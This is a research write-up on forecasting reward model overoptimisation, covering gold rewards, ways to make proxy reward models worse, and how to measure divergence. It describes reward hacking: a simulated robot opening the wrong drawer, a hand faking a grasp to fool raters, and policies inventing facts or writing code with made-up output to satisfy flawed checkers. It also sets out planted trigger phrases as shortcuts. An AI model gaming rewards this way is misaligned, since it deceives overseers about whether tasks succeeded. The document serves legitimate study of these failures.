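Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The proxy was Robometer, a reward model that estimates from video frames whether the robot has succeeded. The simulator recorded which drawers had actually opened.

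Before training, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in 14.1%. Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. In a control experiment, training on the simulator's own measure of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6, which was within the margin of error. The increase in wrong-drawer failures therefore came from the reward model, not from training in general.

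If gold reward is defined as the success rate, there was no overoptimisation in this experiment, because proxy and gold reward both rose. If it is defined as the success rate minus the wrong-drawer rate, gold reward fell by 0.7 points while proxy reward rose. The same forecast could be right or wrong depending on the definition, so researchers have to choose one before looking at the results. They should also record the main types of failure separately.

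The usual checks on a reward model missed this problem. Robometer separated successes from failures well overall (AUC 0.85) but barely separated successes from wrong-drawer failures (AUC 0.54). Most failures involved little progress and scored low, which raised the overall AUC.

Luo and colleagues also derived a rule for predicting which outcomes will become more common. When a KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point,

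growth rate of an outcome's frequency ≈ average reward for that outcome − average reward over all attempts

Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, against 0.32 for all attempts, so the rule predicts that both outcomes will become more common. In another task, the robot had to stack one cube and ignore a decoy. The robot mainly chose between the two cubes, so the researchers compared the scores for stacking each one. Before training, they predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the decoy in one of three arrangements. The decoy rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The rule predicted correctly in nine studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training.

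This is a true forecast, since it uses only the initial policy's behaviour. It doesn't depend on the landscape's shape, but someone has to label the outcomes of 120 to 512 attempts. To be an improvement, a landscape feature would have to predict about as well without those labels.

### Errors that the proxy and gold reward share

A proxy and a gold model may overrate the same kind of response, as with the three image reward models in Kim and Sim's study. The proxy–gold gap doesn't reveal such shared errors.

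One source of shared errors is the pretrained language model from which developers build a reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. Among one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model scored "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical data. The difference narrowed with more data, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the others at that point.

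A proxy trained on a few thousand comparisons may keep much of its base model's bias, and comparing it with a gold model from the same family would not reveal that bias. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for both the gold model and the proxies, and they list the correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real use.

Training data can also produce shared errors. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found that base models began with distinct biases, but all the reward models converged on similar ones after training. Christian and colleagues measured different biases, so both findings may hold. Together they suggest that a gold model should differ from the proxies in both its base model and its preference data.

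Sharing a base model may have only a modest effect. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used two 8-billion-parameter gold models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, and each proxy's correlations with the two differed by at most 0.03. Proxies scored responses from a policy in their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but this bias did not grow with optimisation, so measuring the gap as a change since the start of training removes it. However, all the proxies learned from the same mixture of responses by three model families, and proxies trained on less varied data might behave differently.

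### What the gold reward does not measure

Even a perfect gold model of human labels would miss the cases in which people judge badly. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. People labelled the behaviour a success because of how it looked, so a gold reward based on their labels would have scored it as one too. Gao and colleagues call the absence of such cases the main limitation of their set-up.

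A gold model can also become less reliable as the policy changes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* notes that a gold model can agree with labels on a fixed dataset and still misjudge a trained policy's responses. Dubois and colleagues, for example, trained a policy with PPO on simulated preferences, and its win rate against a reference model rose from 36.7% to 46.8% according to their simulated evaluator. When people judged the responses, the trained policy won 43% of comparisons and the initial policy 44%.

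Their simulator was much better at comparing training methods. When they retrained several of the methods on human preferences and had people judge the results, the models ranked almost the same as in simulation (correlation 0.98). A synthetic gold reward may therefore be good enough to rank proxies even if it is wrong about how much any one policy has improved, but its ranking of proxies has to be checked separately.

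The choice of prompts also limits what the gold reward can detect. Wang and colleagues found that average gold reward levelled off during training instead of falling. They then asked the trained policies about studies, laws and companies that did not exist. Policies trained against one Qwen-based proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained against a Llama-based proxy invented less but became evasive, leaving 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the policy. The evaluation prompts rarely included questions with false premises or no answer, so the average gold reward could not reveal much of the invention.

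### When the gold reward has its own landscape

A neural gold reward also complicates tests of landscape features, because the expected gold reward is itself a function of the policy's weights, with its own variance, gradient and sharpness. A feature might therefore predict how closely the proxy and gold reward models match each other without predicting how closely either matches the true reward.

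Suppose two policies are each trained on a different proxy, and the true reward of each rises by 1 point. Each policy's proxy reward rises by more because it also exploits errors in its proxy. The gold model shares some of these errors and has no others.

| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Extra gain from errors shared with the gold model | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Extra gain from the proxy's own errors | 0.2 | 0.4 |
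| Gap between proxy and gold reward | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Gap between proxy and true reward | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A feature that detects only a proxy's own errors would correctly predict that B has the larger proxy–gold gap. This would count as a success in the experiment, even though A is further from the truth.

Tests of sharpness are especially vulnerable to this mistake. Ackermann and colleagues' theory assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards. A neural gold model may satisfy that assumption better than human judgement does, for instance if it gives nearly equal scores to a correct calculation and one with a single wrong digit, and the experiment would then favour the theory. In their summarisation experiment, a reward model supplied the labels for the Bradley–Terry loss, so the result shows only that the proxy agreed better with another network in flatter regions. Their mathematics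 experiment with a fallible judge doesn't have this weakness, because an exact checker measured true accuracy.

Researchers can test whether a feature detects that a proxy is wrong or only that it is unusual by temporarily replacing the gold model with another proxy of the same size and quality. If the feature predicts the gap between the two proxies as well as it predicts the proxy–gold gap, it is probably detecting only that a proxy is unusual.

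### Checking the gold reward

The easiest safeguard is a second gold model from another family. Wang and colleagues report their comparisons of model families under each of two gold models and under the average. The two gold models agreed on 91.4% of a sample of pairs, but that figure may be inflated because both belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and probably have similar training data. Two language-model judges from a different family provided a better check, agreeing with the averaged gold reward on 85.4% and 86.4% of pairs.

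Researchers should measure how often two gold models agree on responses from heavily optimised policies as well as from the initial policy. The models could agree on more than 90% of ordinary responses and still disagree on the unusual ones that matter most for overoptimisation. If a feature predicts the gap between proxy and gold reward under one gold model but not the other, the forecast probably depends on the first model's peculiarities.

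Repeating the experiment on a task with an exact checker would also be useful. If a feature works there, its success can't be due to similarities between neural networks. Failure would be harder to interpret, since a feature such as sharpness might still work for tasks like summarisation.

A sample of human labels can test whether the gold reward ranks the trained policies correctly. With twenty proxies, people could compare 200 responses from each final policy with responses from the initial one. Each win rate would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is precise enough if the true rates typically differ by 10 points or more. Dubois and colleagues paid about $300 per 1,000 human judgements, so the 4,000 needed here would cost about $1,200. Finding where human-judged quality peaks for each policy would take many times more judgements.

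The sample should be random, since choosing only cases where the gold models disagree would miss the errors they share. Experts with time to check facts and calculations should provide some labels, because crowdworkers may miss the same confidently stated mistakes that the reward models miss.

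## How can a proxy reward model be made worse in controlled ways?

Once the gold reward is fixed, a test of forecasting needs perhaps twenty proxies that differ from it by known, varied amounts. Public reward models differ in base model, data and training all at once, so researchers usually start with one training recipe and deliberately degrade it. The amount of degradation is called the dose. The most common method is to flip some of the preference labels, as did the study that comes closest to a template for testing forecasts.

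### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how well a policy optimised against it performs. They fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten times on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels each time. Each larger set of flips included all the smaller ones, so training sets with 10% and 25% of their labels flipped would differ on only 15% of the labels.

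Each of the ten models then served as the gold reward for the other nine, which gave 90 gold–proxy pairs from ten training runs. The policy was the same Llama model, optimised with best-of-1,280 on 2,733 prompts and with PPO without a KL penalty. For each pair, Wen and colleagues divided the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the gold reward. A ratio of 1 means that optimising the proxy raised the gold reward as much as optimising it directly.

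They measured agreement between accuracy and this ratio with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Tau was 0.656 for best-of-n and 0.465 for PPO, so the more accurate of two proxies was the better one about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with PPO. With PPO, tau also depended on the KL penalty, ranging from 0.37 to 0.55 across four penalties in a separate set of runs.

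Proxies of similar accuracy still gave different results. Best-of-n hardly ever lowered the gold reward when the gold model was the one without flips, but lowered it for nearly every proxy when the gold model was the one with 15% flips. Wen and colleagues compared this with a simple theory in which the proxy is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. In that theory, accuracy determines how much of the gain in proxy reward is also a gain in gold reward (half of it at 75% accuracy, for example). But noise of this kind can't make the gold reward fall, so the proxies must also have had other errors.

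Accuracy was most predictive for PPO when measured on pairs of high-ranked and middling responses, and for best-of-n when measured on pairs of middling and poor responses. Two proxies with equal overall accuracy may therefore differ in accuracy on the pairs that matter most for PPO.

The design has some weaknesses as a template for testing landscape features. All ten models share a base model and most of their labels, so they probably share errors, and the 90 pairs are far from independent. Most of the gold rewards are corrupted too. Wen and colleagues did not measure any landscape features.

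Later studies differ on how well a reward model's accuracy predicts downstream performance. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on a harder benchmark and found that scores correlated strongly with best-of-n results. The scores were less reliable for PPO, because performance could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports much weaker rank correlations: 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO on its own benchmark, and at most 0.14 on two other benchmarks.

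### A catalogue of manipulations

Flipping labels is only one way to damage a proxy. This table lists the probable effects, some of which depend on the initial policy.

| Manipulation | Dose | Accuracy | Landscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | Share of labels flipped | Falls slowly at first | Score differences shrink |
| Bradley–Terry sampling | Temperature β | Falls little if data are plentiful | Scores shrink in proportion to 1/β |
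| Less preference data | Number of pairs | Falls | Uncertain |
| Off-policy data | Share of pairs from other models | Falls on the policy's own responses | Variance often falls |
| Planted shortcut | Size of the bonus, frequency of the trigger | Falls if the trigger is common | Changes if the trigger is common |
| Rank-preserving compression | Slope of the transformation | Unchanged | Variance and gradient fall |

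### Noise in the labels

Random flips shrink the differences between scores even when they leave the ranking alone. Suppose one response should win a comparison with probability p. If a researcher flips a share ε of the labels, it wins with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If 25% of the labels are flipped, a response that should score 3 points higher than another wins 73% of the time instead of 95%, and the lead that best fits those labels is 0.98 points. A 1-point lead shrinks to 0.47. Large leads shrink proportionally more than small ones, so rescaling all the scores by one constant can't fully undo the change.

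*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured the effect of randomly flipping preference labels in a public dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons. For a reward model with 86 million parameters, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy was still above 61% with 30% flipped. The preferred response's average score lead halved at about 16% flips for this model and at about 33% for a 2-billion-parameter model. Random flips also changed the kind of error, since the smaller model's correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flips. The proxy seems to rely more on simple cues as the labels become less informative.

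The damage from flipping a given share of labels can depend heavily on which pairs are flipped. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the largest leads, the smaller model ranked 23% of test pairs differently from its clean counterpart. Flipping the 30% with the smallest leads raised that to 40%, close to the 44% from flipping half of all labels at random.

Flipping preference labels according to length can reduce accuracy more than flipping them at random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested both with direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model and infers rewards from the policy's probabilities. Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 62.3%, but flipping 10% according to length lowered it to 51.7%. With 20% length-dependent flips, accuracy was 54.3%, so flipping more labels doesn't always make the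 proxy less accurate.

Researchers who want flips to depend on a feature such as length still need to control how many there are. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a logistic model that assigns each pair a flip probability based on its features. The researcher adjusts the model until the chosen share of pairs has a high probability of being flipped.

In Bradley–Terry sampling, a temperature β controls the amount of label noise. The better response wins with probability σ(lead/β), where the lead is the difference in gold scores. For a lead of 1 point, that probability is 88% at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 62% at β = 2. Wen and colleagues used β = 0.5 to imitate annotators when comparing ways of testing reward models. The best-fitting scores for a proxy trained on these labels are the gold scores divided by β. With unlimited data, sampling noise therefore changes only the scale,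 which normalisation removes. With limited data, it also causes ranking errors, mostly between responses of similar quality.

Noise in the reward model's training labels is different from noise in the reward during policy training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used the second kind in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained policies on programming problems and flipped test results with probability p, drawing new flips each time. A response with true reward r then receives p + (1 − 2p)r on average. With 10% flips, every slope of the reward landscape is 20% shallower, but the peaks stay in the same places.

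Even so, the pattern of flips affected training. Without noise, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a final score of 0.884. At a flip rate of 10%, it reached 0.883 when all the responses to a prompt had their results flipped together, and 0.852 when each test result flipped independently. Most of these comparisons used only one or two seeds, so the differences are uncertain. Noise that changes at every step gives the policy no lasting errors to exploit, so it is a poor substitute for a flawed reward model, whose errors stay the same throughout training.

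### Less data, or data from other models

Training the proxy on fewer comparisons is the most realistic manipulation, but its effect on the landscape is hard to predict. A proxy with little data might score similar responses erratically, which would raise sharpness, or it might barely learn to separate them, which would lower reward variance. Fewer comparisons also mean fewer training updates if the number of passes through the data stays the same. Keeping the number of updates fixed repeats each comparison more often, which encourages memorisation. A researcher can train a few proxies each way to check whether the choice matters.

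Wen and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, training ten proxies on between one tenth and all of their data. Accuracy predicted best-of-n outcomes significantly less well for these proxies than for proxies ranging in size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They suspect the ten were too similar in accuracy. A study of landscape features could fail for the same reason, so the amounts of data need to differ enough to produce clearly different proxies.

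Replacing some of the proxy's training pairs with off-policy pairs, which compare responses from other models, makes the data less relevant to the policy without changing the number of pairs. The dose is the share of off-policy pairs. Accuracy needs to be measured separately on the policy's own responses and on other models' responses, because in experiments by Razin and colleagues, a larger off-policy share made proxies worse at ranking the policy's responses and generally better at ranking those of other models.

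### Planted shortcuts

A planted shortcut is a feature that earns a high score without improving the response. *RRM* (2024) created one by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. Because the phrase was added only to preferred responses, its presence was an almost perfect sign of the preferred one, even though most preferred responses lacked it.

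A researcher can set the strength of the shortcut more precisely by adding the phrase to some rejected responses as well. If a share p of preferred responses and a share q of rejected ones carry it, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting bonus for the phrase is

bonus = log[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

The bonus is about 0.75 points with p = 10% and q = 5%, and about 2 points with p = 30% and q = 5.5%. A real reward model may learn a smaller bonus, particularly at low doses. In a related experiment, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents on data in which a cue in the prompt usually indicated that they should use a search tool. When the cue was right at least 80% of the time, the agents clearly learned to search in response to it, even on mathematics problems. At 70% and below, the habit largely disappeared. A pilot study should look for such a threshold, since doses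 below it would all produce much the same proxy.

A shortcut's effect on the policy depends on what it rewards the policy for writing. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, planting errors in an otherwise exact checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did rejecting correct answers written in a particular format. Accepting any answer that contained a chosen word was much more harmful. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives the resulting accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

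The difference came from the behaviour that accompanied each word. The model mostly added "Certainly" to a sensible calculation, but with "python" it learned to write code and invent the output. The harm depended on how often the model used the word before training and on how much better than average those responses scored. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

The overall error rate did not determine the outcome. Egashira and colleagues found that accepting wrong answers asymmetrically around the correct one could destroy performance, while accepting them symmetrically only made it level off, even though the error rate was strictly higher. After reviewing 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

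For a forecasting study, the trigger's initial frequency matters as much as the bonus. If the policy uses a phrase once in 1,000 responses, only about 0.2% of response pairs contain it in just one of the two responses. A bonus of 2 points then barely changes the proxy's accuracy or reward variance at the initial policy, even though training may later put the phrase in every response. Such proxies are useful because a landscape feature measured at θ₀ should fail to detect the problem. If the feature appears to detect it, something else probably differs between the proxies.

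To make a trigger common from the start, a researcher can fine-tune the initial policy to use it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) did this by adding the same "Sure" phrase to 80% of the training responses. The researcher then has to train this altered policy against every proxy.

Length is a more natural shortcut, and the easiest way to introduce it is to add a per-word bonus to a finished proxy's scores. Removing an existing length bias from the training data is less precise. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which balancing response lengths reduced the correlation between reward and length, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. Comparing a length-balanced proxy with an ordinary one would therefore mix the effects of several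 changes.

### Changing the scores but not the ranking

Rank-preserving compression applies an increasing function to the scores of a trained proxy. The simplest version multiplies every score by the same number, but normalisation cancels it. Razin and colleagues avoided this problem by compressing the scores on only half of the prompts. They report similar trends with other shares of prompts and other shrinkage factors.

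Applying a piecewise-linear function to the proxy's scores can change the reward landscape on all prompts. Suppose the initial policy's responses all score between −1 and 1, while responses in the reference set used for normalisation range more widely. The researcher can give the function a slope of 0.25 between −1 and 1 and a steeper slope outside, chosen to keep the spread on the reference set the same. For the initial policy (θ₀), this reduces the reward variance to one sixteenth and the gradient norm to one quarter. The middle slope sets the strength of the change, with values above 1 steepening the landscape rather than flattening it.

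The flatness is only local, because the slope increases once training produces responses that score above 1. This is acceptable for testing forecasts, since any feature measured at θ₀ has the same limitation.

### Why accuracy and shape have to vary separately

Suppose a researcher trains twenty proxies on data with 0% to 40% of the labels flipped and finds that the sharper proxies have larger proxy–gold gaps. Flipping more labels may have made the proxies both sharper and less accurate, with only the loss of accuracy widening the gap. The correlation would then reflect only the effect of flipping labels, which the researcher already knew about.

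Controlling for accuracy in the regression helps only if accuracy and sharpness vary separately across proxies. If their correlation is 0.95, the variance of the estimated effect of sharpness is about ten times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so the study needs roughly ten times as many proxies for the same precision.

Across the five ordinary proxies that Razin and colleagues trained for Pythia-2.8B, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses have a correlation of 0.999, calculated from the published values. But when they fine-tuned a smaller policy on the reward models' training data, the same manipulation changed accuracy from 56.7% to 70.2% while variance changed little, and the correlation was only −0.08. They attribute the small change in variance to the fine-tuned policy's responses being more similar to the other models' responses.

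An informative experiment needs to change accuracy and the landscape feature separately, holding the other fixed each time. Off-policy data can change accuracy without changing the feature if the policy is suitable, and rank-preserving transformations change the feature without changing accuracy.

### Building the four combinations

Crossing the two manipulations gives four types of proxy. "Flat" and "sharp" here refer to the landscape around the initial policy.

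| | Flat | Sharp |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Train on clean comparisons of the policy's own responses, then compress the scores | Take the same proxy and stretch the scores |
| Inaccurate | Add a length bonus to the accurate proxy, then compress the scores | Take the same proxy with its length bonus and stretch the scores |

The two proxies in each row share a ranking and differ only in the shape of their scores. If accuracy alone determines the gap at a given KL divergence, the gap will differ between rows but not between columns. If shape also matters, it will also differ between columns. A forecast based on shape would be most useful if the difference between columns has the same direction in both rows.

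Ackermann and colleagues' theory concerns nearly identical responses that receive very different scores by mistake. Stretching the scores is a limited test of this theory because it magnifies correct differences as well as mistaken ones. A proper test requires inaccurate proxies that differ in how erratic their errors are.

One way is to compare two proxies, one made by adding a length bonus to the gold reward and the other by adding a pseudo-random bonus, which a program computes from the exact text of the response. The same text always gets the same pseudo-random bonus, but changing one word gives an unrelated one. If both bonuses are normally distributed, unrelated to quality and as widely spread as the gold scores, each proxy has an accuracy of 75% and twice the variance of the gold reward before normalisation. If the bonuses are twice as widely spread, accuracy is about 65% for both.

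The two proxies should have the same gold curve under best-of-n, which can exploit either bonus by drawing enough samples. Their curves should differ under policy training. A policy can learn to write longer answers, but it can exploit the pseudo-random bonus only by memorising particular responses, because no general habit earns a high one. The erratic proxy may therefore produce the smaller gap despite having far more sharp pairs. That result would be strong evidence against using sharpness in the response as a general forecast.

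A study also has to specify which landscape feature it measures, because these two bonuses affect different ones. The pseudo-random bonus makes the reward change much more sharply from one response to the next, but it largely averages out over the many responses a policy can give, so the expected reward stays nearly as smooth a function of the policy's weights as before. A length bonus can increase the gradient norm even though nearby responses get similar scores, because length can shift in a consistent direction.

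### Checking each proxy before training

A recipe doesn't guarantee the intended proxy, so the researcher has to measure both accuracy and shape before optimising any policy. Accuracy should be measured on pairs of the initial policy's responses, and separately on pairs that include a high-scoring response. With 10,000 independent pairs, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, small enough to confirm a planned difference of 5 points between rows. Accuracy changed little in Wu's experiment, so it is a poor check on label flips by itself. The researcher should also record the average margin by which the preferred response outscores the other.

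The flat and sharp versions of a proxy should have exactly the same accuracy. If their accuracies differ, the transformation has changed the ranking, most likely through rounding. Reward models often run in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and compressing scores in that format can turn close comparisons into ties. Applying the transformation in 32-bit arithmetic reduces this risk, but it can't restore differences that the model has already rounded away.

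Proxies in different columns should differ on the landscape feature by several times its noise floor, and proxies in the same column should match on it. The length bonus raises reward variance, so the inaccurate proxies need a slightly different slope from the accurate ones. If the study concerns sharpness in the response, the researcher can write pairs of responses that differ by a harmless edit, such as swapping in a synonym, and count how often their scores differ by more than a fixed amount.

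When a proxy is made worse by planting phrases in its training data, a separate test is needed to check that it learned to reward them. *InfAlign* (2024) added phrases to the preferred responses in the training data, then tested the reward models on pairs in which the phrase appeared in the rejected response instead. A large fall in accuracy on such pairs shows that the proxy has learned the shortcut. Comparing the scores of the same responses with and without the phrase also shows how many points the phrase adds.

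If a proxy fails a check, the researcher can adjust the dose and rebuild the proxy, as long as the passing thresholds were set in advance and nobody has yet seen a gold reward curve. The researcher has to repeat the checks for every new initial policy. Flat and sharp versions of one proxy share all its ranking errors, so making both versions of five accurate and five inaccurate proxies gives twenty proxies to train against but only ten independent sets of errors.

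## How should optimisation be varied, and how is divergence measured?

Once the proxies have passed their checks, the researcher optimises the same initial policy against each one by increasing amounts, recording the proxy and gold rewards at each stage. This gives two curves per proxy, usually plotted against KL divergence. A forecast predicts one number per proxy, so the researcher has to reduce each pair of curves to a single number, and different ways of doing so can rank the proxies differently.

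### Sweeping best-of-n

Best-of-n is the easiest method to sweep because n is its only setting. The usual formula, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, gives these values:

| n | KL (nats) | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 2.83 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

At large n, each extra nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples, so it makes sense to space the values of n evenly on a logarithmic scale.

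Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper limit on the true divergence. For example, if a policy has two equally likely responses, best-of-n can at most choose the better one every time, so its divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. At n = 1,000, this bound is below 0.01 nats if no response has a probability above about 1 in 200 million. Answers of several paragraphs usually meet that condition, but one-word answers don't. For short answers, Beirami and colleagues offer an estimator based on the initial policy's probability of the selected response.

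Drawing new samples for every n would waste most of them. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a question-answering model that browses the web, gives a way to reuse one pool of N responses per prompt for every n up to N. The researcher sorts the pool by proxy reward, from S₁ (lowest) to S_N (highest), and computes

gold reward of best-of-n ≈ the sum, for i = n to N, of [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] · gold(S_i)

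where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each weight is the share of all possible groups of n responses in which S_i has the highest proxy reward. The estimate is unbiased, and the same weights applied to the proxy's own scores give the proxy curve.

Suppose a pool has four responses whose gold rewards, in order of rising proxy reward, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. For n = 2 the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives an estimated gold reward of 0.58. The estimate is 0.50 for n = 1, 0.53 for n = 3 and 0.40 for n = 4, so overoptimisation begins after n = 2.

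This method suits an experiment with many proxies, because the researcher generates the pool and computes its gold rewards once, then only has to score and re-sort the same responses with each new proxy. The estimates become noisier as n approaches N, because at n = N each prompt contributes a single response. With 128 prompts and a standard deviation of 1 in the selected responses' gold rewards, the standard error at n = N is about 0.09.

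Averaging the gold reward over many prompts is essential. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a description of a tornado, at −0.34, and at n = 30,000 a description of a pothole, at 0.55. The proxy reward rose throughout, but the gold reward shows a clear trend only when averaged over many questions.

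### Checkpoints from reinforcement learning

With reinforcement learning, a single training run provides all the levels of optimisation to be tested. The researcher saves checkpoints during the run, samples responses from each to a fixed set of held-out prompts, and scores them with the proxy and the gold model. The divergence has no simple formula, so the researcher estimates it from the same responses by averaging each one's log-probability under the checkpoint minus its log-probability under the initial policy. If these differences have a standard deviation of 5 nats, 1,000 responses give a standard error of about 0.16 nats.

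In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Checkpoints taken at equal step intervals were therefore roughly evenly spaced in the square root of KL divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports runs of about 460 steps that saved validation responses every 10 steps but model weights only every 50. This saves storage, and scoring with the gold model requires only the responses. A researcher who does the same should record log-probabilities when generating the responses, since the divergence can't be computed later without the weights.

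Policies trained on different proxies reach a given KL divergence at different training steps. To compare them at a fixed KL, for example 10 nats, the researcher can interpolate between the nearest checkpoints on either side of that value. Best-of-n sampling needs separate curves because it and policy training have different effects at equal KL.

### Exponential tilting as a cheap stand-in

The policy that best trades off proxy reward against a KL penalty has a known form:

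π_λ(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(λ · r(x, y))

Here λ is 1 divided by the penalty strength. Aouad and colleagues approximate this policy without training. They take a pool of responses from the initial policy and weight each one in proportion to exp(λr). The weighted average of the gold rewards estimates the tilted policy's gold reward, and the weights also give its divergence from the initial policy. Raising λ from zero traces the curve. In the four-response example, if the proxy rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the gold reward rises from 0.50 to 0.53 at λ = 0.5 (a divergence of 0.14 nats) and falls to 0.46 at λ = 2 (0.93 nats).

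The divergence measured this way can't exceed the logarithm of the pool size, which is 9.0 nats for 8,192 responses. Close to that limit, a few responses carry nearly all the weight, and the estimate becomes unreliable.

Unlike best-of-n, tilting depends on the sizes of the proxy's scores as well as their order. Multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 10, so the curve against KL stays the same, but cubing the scores or compressing the highest ones changes it. Tilting therefore provides a quick first test of whether copies of a proxy with identical rankings but different score shapes overoptimise differently at equal KL.

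Tilting can't replace training in a study of landscape features, however, because it produces the ideal policy directly, without updating any weights. The gradient norm and the sharpness of the landscape therefore can't affect the result. If those features matter because of the route that training takes, only real training runs will show it.

### Fitting the curves and finding the peak

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas described their gold reward curves well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and gold reward measured as the change from the initial policy,

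best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both, α largely sets how fast the gold reward rises at first and β how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues suggest that α reflects ordinary noise in the proxy, while β mostly reflects the proxy's failures on responses unlike its training data.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β exp(α/β − 1).

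A best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25 peaks at d = 2 (a KL divergence of 4 nats, or n ≈ 147), where the gold reward is 1. The gold reward falls to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.83 at n = 8,192. The curve is so flat near its peak that every n from about 68 to 343 gives a gold reward within 1% of the maximum. A little noise can therefore shift the apparent peak to a very different n, even when the peak's height is well measured.

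For reinforcement learning, α = 1 and β = 0.4 put the peak at d = 4.48, or about 20 nats. The formula for the peak's location contains an exponential, so the result is very sensitive to errors in the fit. If the true β were 10% lower, the peak would be at 35 nats. The same percentage error in the best-of-n example would move the peak only from 4 nats to 4.9. A peak extrapolated from the fit is therefore unreliable if training stops before the gold reward falls.

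Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a new experiment up to n = 60,000 well. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small divergences. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixed the slope but made extrapolation substantially worse. Neither formula fitted the proxy reward satisfactorily, which is a reason to compute the proxy–gold gap from measured rather than fitted proxy rewards.

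### How much the amount of preference data explains

Aouad and colleagues ran the most systematic sweep of proxies so far, varying the number of comparisons used to train each one. They begin with a theoretical limit. Suppose every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can raise the average gold reward by more than

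σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first term in the minimum limits how strongly a policy can favour good responses without moving more than K nats. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the comparisons give no information about the rest. At best, the policy can pick the highest of those 2pM, and the highest of m independent normal draws is about σ√(2 log m) above average.

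The limit grows very slowly with data. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a gain of 37% for 500 times the data. The theory also suggests that the KL budget should grow with log(pM). Each extra nat of optimisation requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. The same limit holds when the labels are noisy.

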